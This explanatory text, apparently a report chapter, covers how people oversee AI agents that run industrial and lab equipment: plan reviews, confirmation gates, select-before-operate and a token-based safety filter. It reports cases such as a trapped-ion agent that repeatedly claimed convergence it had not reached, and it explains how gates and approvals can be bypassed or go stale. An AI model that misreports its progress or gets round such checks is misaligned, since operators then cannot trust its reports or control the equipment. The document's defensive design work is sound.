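
The right action also has to be among the candidates. Ren and colleagues include option E for cases where it is not. The person can pick E and supply the missing action, but only if the model scores E high enough to keep it as an option when the other four are bad. If the model has missed a hazard, its four actions all ignore that hazard, and it has no basis for scoring E above them.

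The method also depends on the person answering correctly and on the model receiving an accurate text description of the scene. For equipment, the accurate description may be harder to get, because the agent can be confident in a reading from a faulty sensor.

### Whether agents notice danger

Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE tested how AI agents handled a faulty sensor in a simulated sawmill, according to the trade newspaper Elektroniktidningen. The agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. When a humidity sensor gradually drifted from the true value, none of the models identified the fault and no alarm went off. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation.

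Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, so readers cannot tell from its account how often a current agent would miss such a fault. The test is probably recent, since it is linked to a RISE project that began in April 2026, according to the funder Vinnova's page, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*.

Drift is a hard case because each reading looks normal on its own. Suppose the thermometer in the invented tank reads 6 °C too low. The controller holds the liquid at 86 °C while the agent reads 80 °C, the temperature in the recipe. The only clue is that heating took about a tenth longer than expected. To notice this, the agent would have to know the liquid's volume and the heater's power, and think to calculate the heating time. Conformal prediction would probably not help, because people would have collected the solved examples while the thermometer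 worked.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the RISE simulator, emphasizes what an agent's tools let it see. A reading of 50 °C may be normal in a timber kiln but signal serious trouble in a cooling system, so RISE is working on ways to label each measurement with its unit, its sensor's location and its plausible range. These labels should help an agent that has mixed up two channels, but they seem less likely to reveal slow drift, since a drifting value can stay within its plausible range for a long time.

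*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents whose models take in images as well as text, using 161 simulated household scenes that contain 388 hazards. Some hazards become visible only after the agent has acted. In one scene, the agent has to put an apple on a plate, and discovers that the plate is dirty when it opens the cupboard. The software checks the order of events, so an agent that wipes the plate after putting the apple on it fails, even though the final scene looks fine.

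About a quarter of the hazards call for a precaution before the risky action, such as moving a bottle of oil off the stove before turning on the burner. Lu and colleagues tested how often agents took these precautions with different amounts of prompting. Among agents given only a general reminder about hazards, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the precautions most often.

| What the prompt contained | Precautions taken before the risky action, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
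|---|---|
| A general reminder to consider hazards | 30% |
| An instruction to list the risks before planning | 63% |
| The exact safety conditions to meet | 100% |

The model could evidently carry out the precautions but often failed to think of them. It did much better on duties that come after the risky action, such as turning the stove off, and met 90% of these with only the general reminder. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later duties from the written list of what it has done, but must spot the earlier ones in the images.

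Listing the risks lowered the models' task completion rates. GPT-4o's fell from 81% to 54%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 79% to 75%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The percentages for precautions are based on fewer than a hundred hazards, in a simulator where nobody else moves about. Lu and colleagues measured whether agents took precautions rather than whether they asked questions, but an agent that overlooks the oil bottle has no reason to ask about it either.

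The results are a good reason to copy the tank's known hazards from the grading table into the agent's instructions. This would not cover hazards that nobody has listed, for which an agent's own judgement would be most valuable.

### When the agent does not know it is stuck

Agents can also fail to notice that their approach has stopped working. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 that wrote and ran experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields and controlled with lasers. A separate authorization system stood between the agent and the hardware. The agent handled routine calibration well and needed the operator's advice in only one of five stages. The operator advised it to take more measurements, apply a stricter test to the fits and find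 a faster sequence.

The agent had trouble with a harder task, cancelling the magnetic noise that mains electricity produces at 60 hertz and its multiples. It sent a coil a waveform meant to oppose the noise, adjusted the waveform's strength and delay, and measured how long the ion's quantum state survived. The results improved a good deal and then levelled off, because the coil and its amplifier shift each frequency by a different amount and no single delay can cancel them all.

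The solution was to correct each frequency separately, but the agent kept adjusting its two numbers and repeatedly reported that it had converged. It also fitted a standard smooth decay curve to a signal that collapsed and then revived. With repeated advice from the operator, it reached a survival time of about 1.5 milliseconds, whereas the uncorrected signal had first collapsed after about 0.18 milliseconds.

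Afterwards, Wang and colleagues took four of the problems on which the agent had needed redirecting and gave them to the same model as clear questions in a new session. It answered all four correctly, so it had the necessary physics knowledge. The researchers attribute the need for redirection to the session's history, because each round of adjustment adds to the text the model works from and makes another round the most likely continuation. They caution that this explanation is based on a single campaign and specific versions of the model.

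An agent that believes it has converged has no reason to ask for help. Scoring its options probably would not have exposed the problem either. The same session would have produced all four candidates, and they might all have been new values for the same two numbers, whereas the right action would have been option E.

Since the agent answered correctly in fresh sessions, letting ordinary software decide when to raise the question may be a partial remedy. Wang and colleagues propose detecting a poor fit automatically, prompting the agent to criticize its own model, and restarting the session at intervals. They are also designing a second agent that keeps the goal and the record of past attempts but runs no hardware. They have not yet reported how well it works. For the tank, software could do part of this job by counting washes, then stopping the agent and calling the operator if the tank is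 still dirty after the second.

### Adding questions to fixed approvals

Asking works best when the difficulty is visible in the text the agent receives. The operator may ask for "the cleaner" when there are two, or the recipe may specify 80 °C when, according to a note in the shift log, today's residue burns on at 75 °C. Step 6 of the cleaning job has no approval point in the fixed scheme, so a question there adds a check. It may also be a better check than a request for permission, since an operator who has to choose between two temperatures can't just press "yes".

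Severe steps need more than this. In the invented figures for draining the tank, the expected loss was 100 euros a run without a check and 10 euros with an operator who caught 90% of harmful requests. If the agent decides when to ask, the operator sees only some of those requests. Call that share a. The expected loss in euros is then

100 × (1 − 0.9 × a)

If a were 0.30, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro took precautions after a general reminder, the loss would be 73 euros. At 0.63, the rate when it listed the risks first, the loss would be 43 euros. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because rates from simulated homes can't predict how often an agent would ask about a tank. Even if the operator caught every harmful request the agent raised, the loss at the higher rate would be 37 euros, still more than with the fixed approval. To match the fixed approval, the agent would have to ask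 every time it was about to drain the tank wrongly, and an agent that could recognize those occasions would have little reason to make the mistake.

Step 1 is worse still, because the agent's readings can all be correct while someone is inside the tank. In that case, no confidence threshold will make the agent ask a human.

Engineers should therefore use an agent's uncertainty only to add questions. Steps 1, 5 and 8 still need approval however confident the agent is, and at the other steps the agent asks when more than one option passes the threshold. An agent that asked as often as the kitchen robot would soon tire its operator. On steps where a mistake would do little harm, engineers can accept a higher ε, which generally means fewer questions.

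## Reviewing the whole plan before the equipment moves

An approval point only works for a step that the agent tries to carry out. If the agent in the invented cleaning job forgets to close the valve to the food line, it sends no request about that valve, and the operator who later approves the caustic may not notice the missing step. In a plan review, a person inspects the full list of intended steps before the first one begins. This is the best chance to catch a missing step or a wrong order. It is also the easiest time to refuse, because the tank is still empty.

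Some agents have no plan to review because they choose one action at a time, looking at each result before choosing the next. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) argues that this works badly for complex jobs, since early errors can spread and there are few natural points for a person to step in before an irreversible action. The software framework, also called Osprey, underlies the agent at the Advanced Light Source and makes the model write a complete plan before using any tool. The drawback is that the agent has to plan with only the information it has at the start.

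### From request to approved plan

The agent first writes down every step with its inputs, outputs and the earlier steps it depends on. In Osprey's tutorial example, a user asks which turbines in a wind farm have underperformed over the past two weeks. The first of the plan's six steps converts "past two weeks" into exact dates, and the next uses them to fetch the turbine readings. Once the dependencies are written down, software can spot a step that needs a result no earlier step produces.

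Ordinary software then checks limits and permissions. Du and colleagues report that the version of Osprey at the Advanced Photon Source compares each write with a list of allowed channels and a limit for each channel. Fixed limits don't show whether a permitted value suits the job. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors. The safety software there limits what the machine can do but has no model of the coating process, so a recipe could pass every check and still make a bad mirror. The researchers therefore judge the finished coating separately.

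A simulation can catch some errors that these checks miss. A digital twin is a virtual replica of a particular machine that responds to the same commands. Software runs the plan on the twin and looks for any predicted level, temperature or position that crosses a limit. For example, a plan that mistakenly fills the tank with 1,000 litres of water twice would pass a limit on each filling, but the simulated tank would overflow. (Engineers can also simulate a single script just before it runs.)

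A person then reads the plan along with the simulation's results. Osprey lets the operator approve, edit or reject individual steps, and it saves the state of the job while it waits. If the operator edits a step, the software should repeat its checks and the simulation, because the earlier results apply to the plan before the edit. Users can switch Osprey's plan review on or off with a typed command while the system is running. A facility that relies on plan review as a safeguard should prevent users from switching it off.

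Finally, the software freezes the approved plan, which it can do by storing the plan with a fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. The tool server then rejects any command that isn't part of the stored plan. Without this step, the equipment might carry out a plan the operator didn't approve.

Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target, a specific change and the conditions under which the approval is valid, and checking all three again before execution. They warn that an agent must not treat its memory of a past approval as permission for a later action. If the operator approved 20 litres of caustic on Monday, the agent still needs a new approval on Tuesday.

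### An undulator scan at the Advanced Light Source

Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues describe a real experiment in which the agent at the Advanced Light Source followed much of this sequence. The accelerator has more than 230,000 control channels, and the agent looks up channel names in a database of about 10,000 important ones.

The experiment involved undulators, rows of magnets that make passing electrons emit X-rays. Staff can widen or narrow the gap between the magnets, which changes the X-rays but also affects the electron beam that dozens of other experiments depend on. A user wanted to know whether the beam's size depended on which way the gap was moving, an effect called hysteresis.

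The user asked the agent to find the largest and smallest gap of each undulator over the last three days, then write a script to move each undulator from its largest gap to its smallest and back, sampling the range at 30 points. At each point, the script would wait five seconds for the magnets to settle, then measure the vertical beam size five times at five measurements a second. The agent turned this request into a six-stage plan.

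| Stage | What the agent does | Effect on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Time range | Converts "the last three days" into exact dates | None |
| Channels | Matches phrases such as "ID gap" to exact channel names | None |
| Archive | Fetches the recorded gap readings | None |
| Analysis | Finds the largest and smallest gaps | None |
| Measurement | Moves the undulators and measures the beam | Writes |
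| Plot | Draws beam size against gap | None |

The agent wrote three scripts, one for each of the last three stages. For each script, the model first outlined the code, then specified the form of the results, and then wrote the code. Software analysed the code, and a person could read it before it ran. Under the laboratory's rule for writes, the measurement script could not move anything until an operator approved it.

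That single approval of the script covered roughly 600 movements. Thirty points in each direction make about 60 settings per undulator, and each setting takes about six seconds, so one undulator takes about six minutes. The whole measurement took about an hour, which would be enough for ten undulators. The approval only protects the accelerator if the operator understands the loop and the range it runs over.

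The agent cut the preparation from several hours of writing and debugging scripts to a few minutes. The measurement was no faster, and it found no significant hysteresis. Hellert and colleagues do not report how long the operator spent reviewing the plan and the code. That time should be included in the comparison, because people who write a script themselves already know what it does.

Their paper reports one successful demonstration, which shows that the method can work on a live accelerator but not how often reviewers reject bad plans. It doesn't report how many plans the agent got wrong or how many an operator sent back, and it describes no simulation of the plan.

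The review can be easier when the agent writes less code. At the Advanced Photon Source, the agent measures the quality of the electron beam with an existing routine. It chooses the configuration and runs the magnet scan, but it does not write the scan's logic. Du and colleagues consider this more robust wherever a validated routine exists. The reviewer has to check only whether the agent picked the right routine and settings.

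### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, described the drives in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Human drivers had planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers for the previous 28 years.

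JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Claude then used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built the route from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The route consisted of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions.

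The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements the rover transmits about its own state. They wanted to confirm that the commands would work with the rover's software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. The number of variables is a poor measure of how many kinds of error the twin can reveal, and neither JPL nor Anthropic mentions any error found with the twin.

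When the engineers reviewed the route themselves, they changed a part of it that passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided that part more finely. Anthropic calls the changes minor. JPL credits the AI with creating the route "without the input of human route planners", which fits Claude's draft better than the version sent to Mars.

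The reviewers improved the route because they had information that the agent lacked. Someone who had only reread the orbital images might well have approved the draft unchanged. This suggests that the tank's operator should look at the tank and then read the plan with the shift log open, instead of checking the agent's list against the same readings the agent used.

### Why the review comes before sending

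At the time of the drives, a signal took about 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. If an operator on Earth had seen the rover's wheels start to slip and immediately sent a command to stop, the command would have arrived about 40 minutes after the slipping began. At its average speed on 10 December, when it covered 246 metres in two and a half hours, the rover could have driven about 65 metres further by then. A rover that keeps driving can get stuck, as Spirit did in 2009 when it drove into a sand trap and never got out.

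The drivers send the plan and see the results later, so their main check on a drive is reviewing the plan before they send it. The rover has to handle anything that needs a faster response.

The rover still made many decisions itself on these drives. Its navigation software, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints. An animation in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths AutoNav was comparing from moment to moment on 10 December. Human planners use the animation after a drive to understand why the rover took one path over another.

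AutoNav also stops the rover when it can't find a safe path or has used up its time. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, treat most such stops as a normal end to a drive. Since October 2023, other software on the rover has adjusted the rover's schedule to actual conditions and to how long each activity takes, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*.

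The reviewers therefore approved waypoints rather than the exact tracks of the wheels, which left the rover some freedom between them. Planners can restrict that freedom by marking keep-out zones, which the rover must not enter. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 December 2025, Perseverance had covered about three-quarters of its total distance in a mode that avoids both these zones and the hazards the rover detects itself.

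Two successful drives are encouraging but are weak evidence of how often Claude's routes would need serious correction. The engineers estimate that the method will halve their planning time, according to a page published by the company that makes the model. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) still described NASA as testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

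### What a plan should show its reader

A reviewer needs to see both the commands and a description of them in words, because commands alone leave the reviewer guessing what each one is for, and a description alone may not match what the software will do. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN that would show the operator a plain-language justification next to a preview of the low-level operations. The assistant's first pilot is read-only, so nobody has yet tested whether the preview helps.

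The plan should also show the starting state the agent assumes, with the time of each reading. It should give limits and a fallback for each step, and mark the points of no return. It should list at the top any protection it switches off, with the reason.

Perseverance's planners once had a good reason to switch off a safeguard. The rover measures how much it is slipping by tracking features in its camera images, and it stops when this fails too often. One stretch of ground had so few visible features that the rover had stopped on two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled the standard protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground had already proved firm, and according to the design specifications, the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. A reviewer needs written reasons to distinguish a change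 like this from one an agent makes because a safeguard keeps stopping the job.

Before listing the steps, the plan for the invented tank could briefly state the assumed state of the equipment: at 08:10 the tank was empty and rinsed, the hatch was shut, the heater was off, and the shift log had a note that today's residue burns on at 75 °C.

| Step (invented example) | Limits | Can the operator still call off the job afterwards? | Fallback |
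|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the tank is empty and its hatch shut | A look inside within 10 minutes of filling | Yes | Do not start |
| 2. Set the valves | Food line shut, washing circuit open | Yes | Keep the water off |
| 3. Fill with water | 950 to 1,050 litres | Yes, by draining the water | Shut the water valve |
| 4. Start the pump | Flow within 30 seconds | Yes | Stop the pump |
| 5. Add caustic | 20 litres, once | No, the tank needs draining and rinsing | Shut the caustic valve and call the operator |
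| 6. Heat | 80 °C | No | Heater off, pump on |
| 7. Circulate | 30 minutes, with one repeat at most | No | Heater off, pump on |
| 8. Cool and drain | Below 40 °C, to the caustic waste drain only | No, the liquid has gone | Keep the drain valve shut |

The operator can now see 80 °C in the plan and 75 °C in the note above it. Without a plan review, the operator would see that conflict only when the notice for step 6 arrived, with the caustic already in the tank. The operator changes the step's temperature to 72 °C and the circulation time to 45 minutes, and the software runs its checks again.

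The plan also shows that the job becomes harder to abandon at step 5. Before then, the operator can stop and lose only some water, but afterwards someone would have to deal with 1,000 litres of caustic solution. The approvals at steps 1, 5 and 8 therefore remain in place after a plan review. A person who reads the plan at 08:15 can't know whether the tank will be empty when the water comes in, or whether the valves will have shut before the caustic comes in.

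### What a review cannot foresee

A digital twin contains only what its builders put into it. In the simulated tank, a valve shuts when it receives the command, but a real valve with grit under its seal may not. The twin would also show no problem with heating the liquid to 80 °C unless someone had entered how today's residue behaves.

Perseverance has met hazards that nobody could see in the images. Verma and colleagues report two occasions when a steering motor stalled because a wheel was pushing against a rock. They concluded that only a small part of each rock was showing and the rest was held firmly underground. Later, on the climb out of the crater, planners expected an easy drive up a slope of 15 to 20 degrees because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped early. Human planners were responsible for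 these routes, so the problem isn't specific to AI. A second reviewer with the same images would probably have approved the routes too.

Plans also contain choices that depend on later measurements. If a plan has three points where a measurement decides between two actions, it can unfold in up to eight ways, and with ten such points, up to 1,024. A reviewer can't read them all, so they have to approve a range or a maximum number of repeats, as in step 7 of the tank plan.

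The undulator scan had a dependency of this kind. The agent took the largest and smallest gaps from the archive, so it did not have those numbers when it wrote the plan. If a faulty sensor had briefly recorded a gap of zero in the previous three days, the agent might have tried to close the magnets completely. Fixed limits on the channel could stop this, and so could an operator who noticed the zero in the finished script. An operator who had approved only the words "from maximum to minimum gap" could not have seen it. When a value comes from an earlier step, someone should approve the value once it is known, unless the original plan set a range for it.

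The equipment can also change after approval. Between 08:15, when the operator approves the plan, and 10:00, when the job starts, a mechanic may open the hatch and climb into the tank, making the same plan unsafe. The CERN proposal would check each command's preconditions against the current state of the equipment and block the command if they no longer hold. That only works for conditions a sensor can detect, so the approval also needs an expiry time. For the tank, the visual check of the inside expires after ten minutes, while the choice of cleaner can remain approved for the whole shift.

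### When a changed plan has to go back

Some agents revise their own plans. Osprey retries a failed step a limited number of times and can then write a new plan, so the agent may end up following a plan the operator never read. At the Advanced Light Source, any write in the new plan would still need approval. Engineers at a plant that relies on a single review at the start have to decide which changes to the plan invalidate that review.

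A reasonable test is whether the change could have altered the reviewer's decision. For the tank, that gives the following rules.

| Change after approval (invented example) | Renewed approval? |
|---|---|
| The agent adds, drops or reorders a step | Yes |
| A command goes to a different valve, pump or channel | Yes |
| A value leaves its approved range, such as 25 litres of caustic instead of 20 | Yes |
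| Someone or something alters a script, however slightly | Yes |
| A limit becomes looser, or a fallback changes | Yes |
| The equipment no longer matches the assumed state, or the approval has expired | Yes |
| A value changes within its range, such as 990 litres of water instead of 1,000 | No |
| The agent repeats a reading | No |
| The agent uses the one repeat wash that the plan allows | No |
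| The agent stops early and carries out the approved fallback | No |

The rule about scripts is strict because a small edit can have a large effect. One extra zero turns 20 litres into 200, and software can't reliably distinguish a harmless correction from a dangerous one. The agent may stop early without permission because a leak can get worse while it waits.

When a plan comes back for review partway through a job, it has to start from the equipment's current state. If the heater fails at 60 °C, the operator has to judge a plan that begins with a tank full of warm caustic, which will still be there if the operator rejects the plan. During the review, the tank should stay in a safe state, here with the heater off and the pump running. The operator should see all the remaining steps with the changes marked, because a change in one step can affect the others. For example, a weaker wash at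 60 °C may need longer circulation and a second rinse.

A plan that keeps coming back for review uses up the operator's attention just as unnecessary approvals do. If it comes back every morning because the tank holds 940 litres instead of 950, an engineer should find out whether the allowed range is too narrow or the level sensor is wrong.

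## Approving a single step: how a confirmation gate works

After the plan review, the agent in the hypothetical cleaning job still needs separate approval at steps 1, 5 and 8. A confirmation gate holds back the command for each of these steps until the operator answers. The gate should be separate from the agent and sit on the only path to the equipment. If the agent's program both requests approval and sends the command, a single fault in that program can skip the request.

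At step 5, the agent adds 20 litres of caustic. A complete gate deals with that command in seven parts.

| Part of the gate | What happens at step 5 (invented example) | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact command | The agent submits "tank 2, caustic valve, 20 litres", and the gate stores it | The operator approves "add the cleaner", and the agent picks the amount afterwards |
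| 2. Fixed limits | Software confirms that 20 litres is under the limit of 25 | The operator has to spot every 200 that should have been 20 |
| 3. Display | The operator sees the stored command next to live readings | The operator judges the agent's description, which may not match the command |
| 4. Approval of this command alone | The operator's yes releases the stored command and nothing else | A yes meant for a cold rinse releases the caustic |
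| 5. Second reading | The gate reads the valves again just before it acts | A mechanic has reopened the food line since the operator looked |
| 6. Execution | The gate sends the command once and cancels the approval | A reply goes missing, the agent tries again, and the tank gets 40 litres |
| 7. Record | The gate logs the command, the readings, the approver's name and the result | Nobody can tell later whether the operator approved the caustic or the agent added it unasked |

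The system checks each request against the fixed limits before the operator sees it, so that nobody spends attention on requests that can't be right. As in a plan review, the limits should also apply to the operator's own changes. If an operator means to type 18 litres but types 180, the system should refuse the entry as it would refuse the same request from the agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 systems that pause an agent for approval, most of which ask about each command or call. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit a command as well as approve or reject it.

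*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate for agents in business software that handles the exact command and the approval well. It stores the complete call, including the tool's name, parameters and risk assessment, and sends a request to the designated approvers. If they agree, it resumes the call with the same parameters, so nothing in the agent's conversation can alter the command in the meantime. But it doesn't check conditions again between approval and execution. That may be fine for a purchase order, which usually has the same effect an hour later. In the tank, 20 litres is the right amount only while the food line is shut, so a gate for equipment also needs the second reading. If a reading has left its range, the gate should discard the approval and ask again.

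The same design lets the agent work on other tasks while a request is pending, so one slow answer doesn't hold up a whole session. When it controls equipment, the agent should only take readings while it waits. If it started draining the tank while the operator was considering the caustic request, it would change the situation the operator was judging.

### Select-before-operate in the power grid

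Power-grid engineers were using a similar procedure long before language models controlled physical equipment. When a control room opens a circuit breaker, a switch that can cut off power to a whole district, its software can send one message to select the breaker and a second to operate it. This procedure, called select-before-operate, is part of IEC 61850, a standard for communication with protection and switching equipment. It is also part of DNP3, a protocol that North American electric utilities use extensively, according to *Design and Evaluation of A Cyber-Physical Resilient Power System Testbed* (2020).

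Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations* describes the DNP3 exchange. The control room's software sends a select message containing every detail of the command, and the device sends the same details back. The software compares the two and, if they match, sends the details again as an operate message. The device compares this with the select message and acts only if the two are identical.

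When the device refuses a command, it returns a code for the reason, with separate codes for an operate message that came too late, an operate message with no matching select, a value out of range, and an unauthorized sender. Agents would benefit from refusals this specific, because an agent that learns only that a command failed may send it again.

IEC 61850 also reserves the equipment. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, once a client (a control room or a program) has selected a breaker, that client has exclusive use of it until the command ends or a time limit runs out. In the standard's stricter mode, other clients get a refusal, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. The stricter mode also requires the select message to contain the value, such as open or closed, whereas the ordinary select only names the breaker. Including the value is like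 approving "20 litres through the caustic valve" rather than just "the caustic valve".

In the standard's stricter mode, called "enhanced security", the device monitors the result and reports at the end whether the command worked. NettedAutomation (2015) warns that the name has nothing to do with cybersecurity.

The time limits are short. On the relay covered by the manual *869 Motor Protection System*, engineers can set the limit from half a second to one minute. Another manual, *Line distance protection REL650 2.2 IEC*, defines the limit as the time the operator has to execute the command after selecting the object. If the operate message arrives later, the device returns "Object-not-selected" and the operator has to start again. A short limit frees the breaker quickly for other users. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021) notes that under DNP3, a remote unit can handle only one such sequence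 at a time.

Select-before-operate doesn't guarantee that a person makes the decision. An operator may send the two messages separately and look at the screen in between, but Software Toolbox's program can send both after a single click. The exchange then catches a garbled message or a second client acting at the same time, but not a wrong decision. An agent that could send both messages could complete the sequence without a person.

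It therefore makes sense for an agent to get the operator's approval before sending the select and operate messages. If the agent selected the valve first, the operator might have less than a minute to read the request, and nobody else could use the valve in the meantime. Engineers should also check which mode their software uses. Software Toolbox's default is "Direct Operate", a single message with no further checks.

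Even a successful exchange may not show that the equipment moved. Software Toolbox says the device's confirmation means the operation succeeded, but its list of codes defines "accepted" as a request that the device has started or queued.

### A gate for code the agent has just written

The agent in the trapped-ion experiment by Wang and colleagues wrote its own control scripts, and a single script could contain far more hardware operations than anyone could approve one at a time. The researchers put a program called the safety filter between the agent and the tool server. The agent had no other connection to the equipment, and the filter forwarded a call only if it had issued a token for that call.

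A token is an electronic permission for one tool call with exactly specified contents. The filter cancels it when the call runs, so the agent can't reuse it or transfer it to a different call. Two simultaneous calls can't share a token either. If the tank had such a gate, a token for 20 litres would not release 21 litres or a second 20.

For ordinary scripts, the filter issues tokens automatically. It first checks the code against a list of forbidden constructs. Then it runs the script on a separate computer, where software models replace the real devices. The simulation lists, line by line, every operation the script would perform, such as setting a frequency, a voltage or the length of a pulse. The filter compares each value with the limits the operator has set for that device. If any value is too high, the whole script stays blocked.

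The filter also blocks a script and passes it to a person when the simulation can't reach a definite result, for example because its computer is offline. A gate that let commands through whenever its checker was down would offer the least protection when other things were also going wrong.

Sensitive operations, mainly those that could irreversibly damage the hardware, always need a token from a person. Wang and colleagues also want a person to approve switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because that would lose all of them and force a full reload. The waveform generator used to counter the magnetic noise also needed human tokens, because the simulation doesn't cover it.

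Some hardware is off limits altogether. In the configuration, the operator forbids any script from using the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent. This is the simplest of the three protections and the hardest to get wrong.

The filter records every call and decision in an append-only log. People can use the log to reconstruct a campaign that ran over many sessions, even though the agent kept only its notes from one session to the next.

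Wang and colleagues tested whether the filter would block legitimate work by giving it 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all of them. This is encouraging because people tend to look for ways around a gate that keeps refusing good work. If the scripts were a random sample of ordinary work, zero refusals in 631 would still be consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 1 in 200. The researchers credit the design, which uses fixed rules for every decision and no language model. Fixed rules make the decisions repeatable, but a limit that is too tight would block the same good script every time, so the result also depends on how well the operators chose their limits.

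In deliberate attempts to defeat it, the filter enforced its limits on the actions it covers, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that it would stop a determined attacker.

### What the trapped-ion filter does not judge

The filter protects hardware but doesn't check whether an experiment is sensible, so a script can stay within every limit and still measure nothing useful. The researchers expect the agent to discover such errors from its results, which is reasonable when a bad run wastes a few minutes. In the tank, a permitted but wrong temperature would show up in the results only after the residue had burned on.

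The filter's limits also cover only the devices the operator has declared. Wang and colleagues write in their description of the design that the filter blocks any call to an undeclared device and sends it to a person, but in their summary of the tests they list undeclared channels as out of scope and say that calls to them pass. Anyone who copies the system should test which is true of their own installation, using a harmless channel. The operator also has to write any limit on a combination of devices, such as the total power of several channels that feed one laser beam. Without that limit, the beam could be too strong even if each channel was within its own limit.

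A third gap is scripts whose actions depend on a measurement. The simulation has no real ions, so its light detector always reports zero, and the script always follows the branch for zero. The filter never checks the other branches. It rejects scripts that branch on a measurement in an obvious way, but it can't recognize every form. For the tank, a script might read "if the flow is low, open the second valve". A simulation in which the flow is always normal would never open that valve. The calibration scripts in the experiment avoid this problem because they fix every hardware operation before taking any measurement.

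A smaller weakness is that approvals never expire. Once a script passes, the filter stores its fingerprint and approves identical copies without simulating them again. If the operator lowers a limit on Tuesday, a script that passed on Monday can still run under Monday's limit until the operator cancels its approval by hand. The researchers accepted this because simulating every script again after each change would take too long during routine tuning. For a process plant, it would be safer to store the version of the limits with each approval and reject approvals made under an older version.

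### The record that counts as permission

Du and colleagues recommend a similar separation for the whole Advanced Photon Source. They warn that an agent's memory of an approval, its plan, and its statement that a task is complete must not replace the records of what someone authorized and what the equipment did. In the tank job, a plan that includes caustic is not permission to add it, and the message "caustic added" doesn't prove that caustic left the drum. Plans, memories and messages are all text from a language model, and a model summarizing a long session could easily change "the operator asked about the caustic" to "the operator approved the caustic".

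The recommendations give each part of the system its own limited authority. The agent investigates and proposes. The orchestrator, a program that keeps track of tasks, may pass work to a second agent, but this gives the second agent no extra permissions. The services closest to the equipment check permissions and report what happened. Shared memory holds evidence and reviewed procedures but can't authorize anything. The rules for an action apply however it is started, so a script or notebook must not bypass the gate.

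Du and colleagues want the log to contain the caller's verified identity, the tool, the checked arguments, the result, any operator override and who held the lock on the instrument. They also say that software must not report a cancellation as complete until the service confirms it. An operator who presses "cancel" during the caustic step needs to know whether the valve is shut or the command to shut it is still on its way.

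The separation can leave a gap, as it does in BAIT MCP, a tool server at the facility. BAIT MCP gives agents access to instruments built on a standard template that dozens of the facility's beamlines use, but it has no confirmation gate. Two of its tools, which set a device and run a plan, act as soon as an agent calls them. The server passes commands to a queue that runs one operation at a time, so a command to move a motor during a scan is refused. The queue can't detect when a person moves the motor by another route.

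The server deliberately leaves approval to the harness, the program that runs the model and talks to the operator, so that all requests appear in one place and follow one policy. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a harness without a gate will move the hardware with no review. Their plans for the whole facility are stricter. The harness may display the approval request, but the service that carries out the command should enforce the conditions of the approval. This arrangement is better because people often replace harnesses, and a check in that service keeps working when they do.

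Du and colleagues don't report how many harmful commands an approval has stopped.

### What the operator should see

Step 6 of the tank job, heating, normally needs only a notice because warming the cold tank takes over half an hour. Suppose, though, that the liquid has been at 72 °C for ten minutes, as the operator decided during the plan review, and the agent then asks to raise it to 80 °C. That temperature is outside the approved plan, and the operator would have much less time to object, since a 100-kilowatt heater would warm the liquid from 72 °C to 75 °C in about two minutes. The request therefore goes to the gate.

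A poor screen would show only "Approve heating?" and two buttons. The operator expects the tank to be heating at this point and would probably say yes. The screen would not show that the temperature is about to change, or that the operator rejected the new value three hours earlier. A better screen would show the following.

| Field (invented example) | What the operator sees at 11:12 | Where it comes from |
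|---|---|---|
| Command | Raise the set temperature of tank 2 from 72 °C to 80 °C | The stored command |
| Approved plan | 72 °C for 45 minutes, lowered from 80 °C at 08:15 because of residue | The stored plan |
| Tank now | 72 °C, 1,020 litres, flow 150 litres a minute, read 4 seconds ago | The control system |
| Agent's reason | The recipe gives 80 °C | The agent |
| Worst result | From 75 °C, in about 2 minutes, residue burns on to the wall and the factory loses a day's production | The grading table and the shift log |
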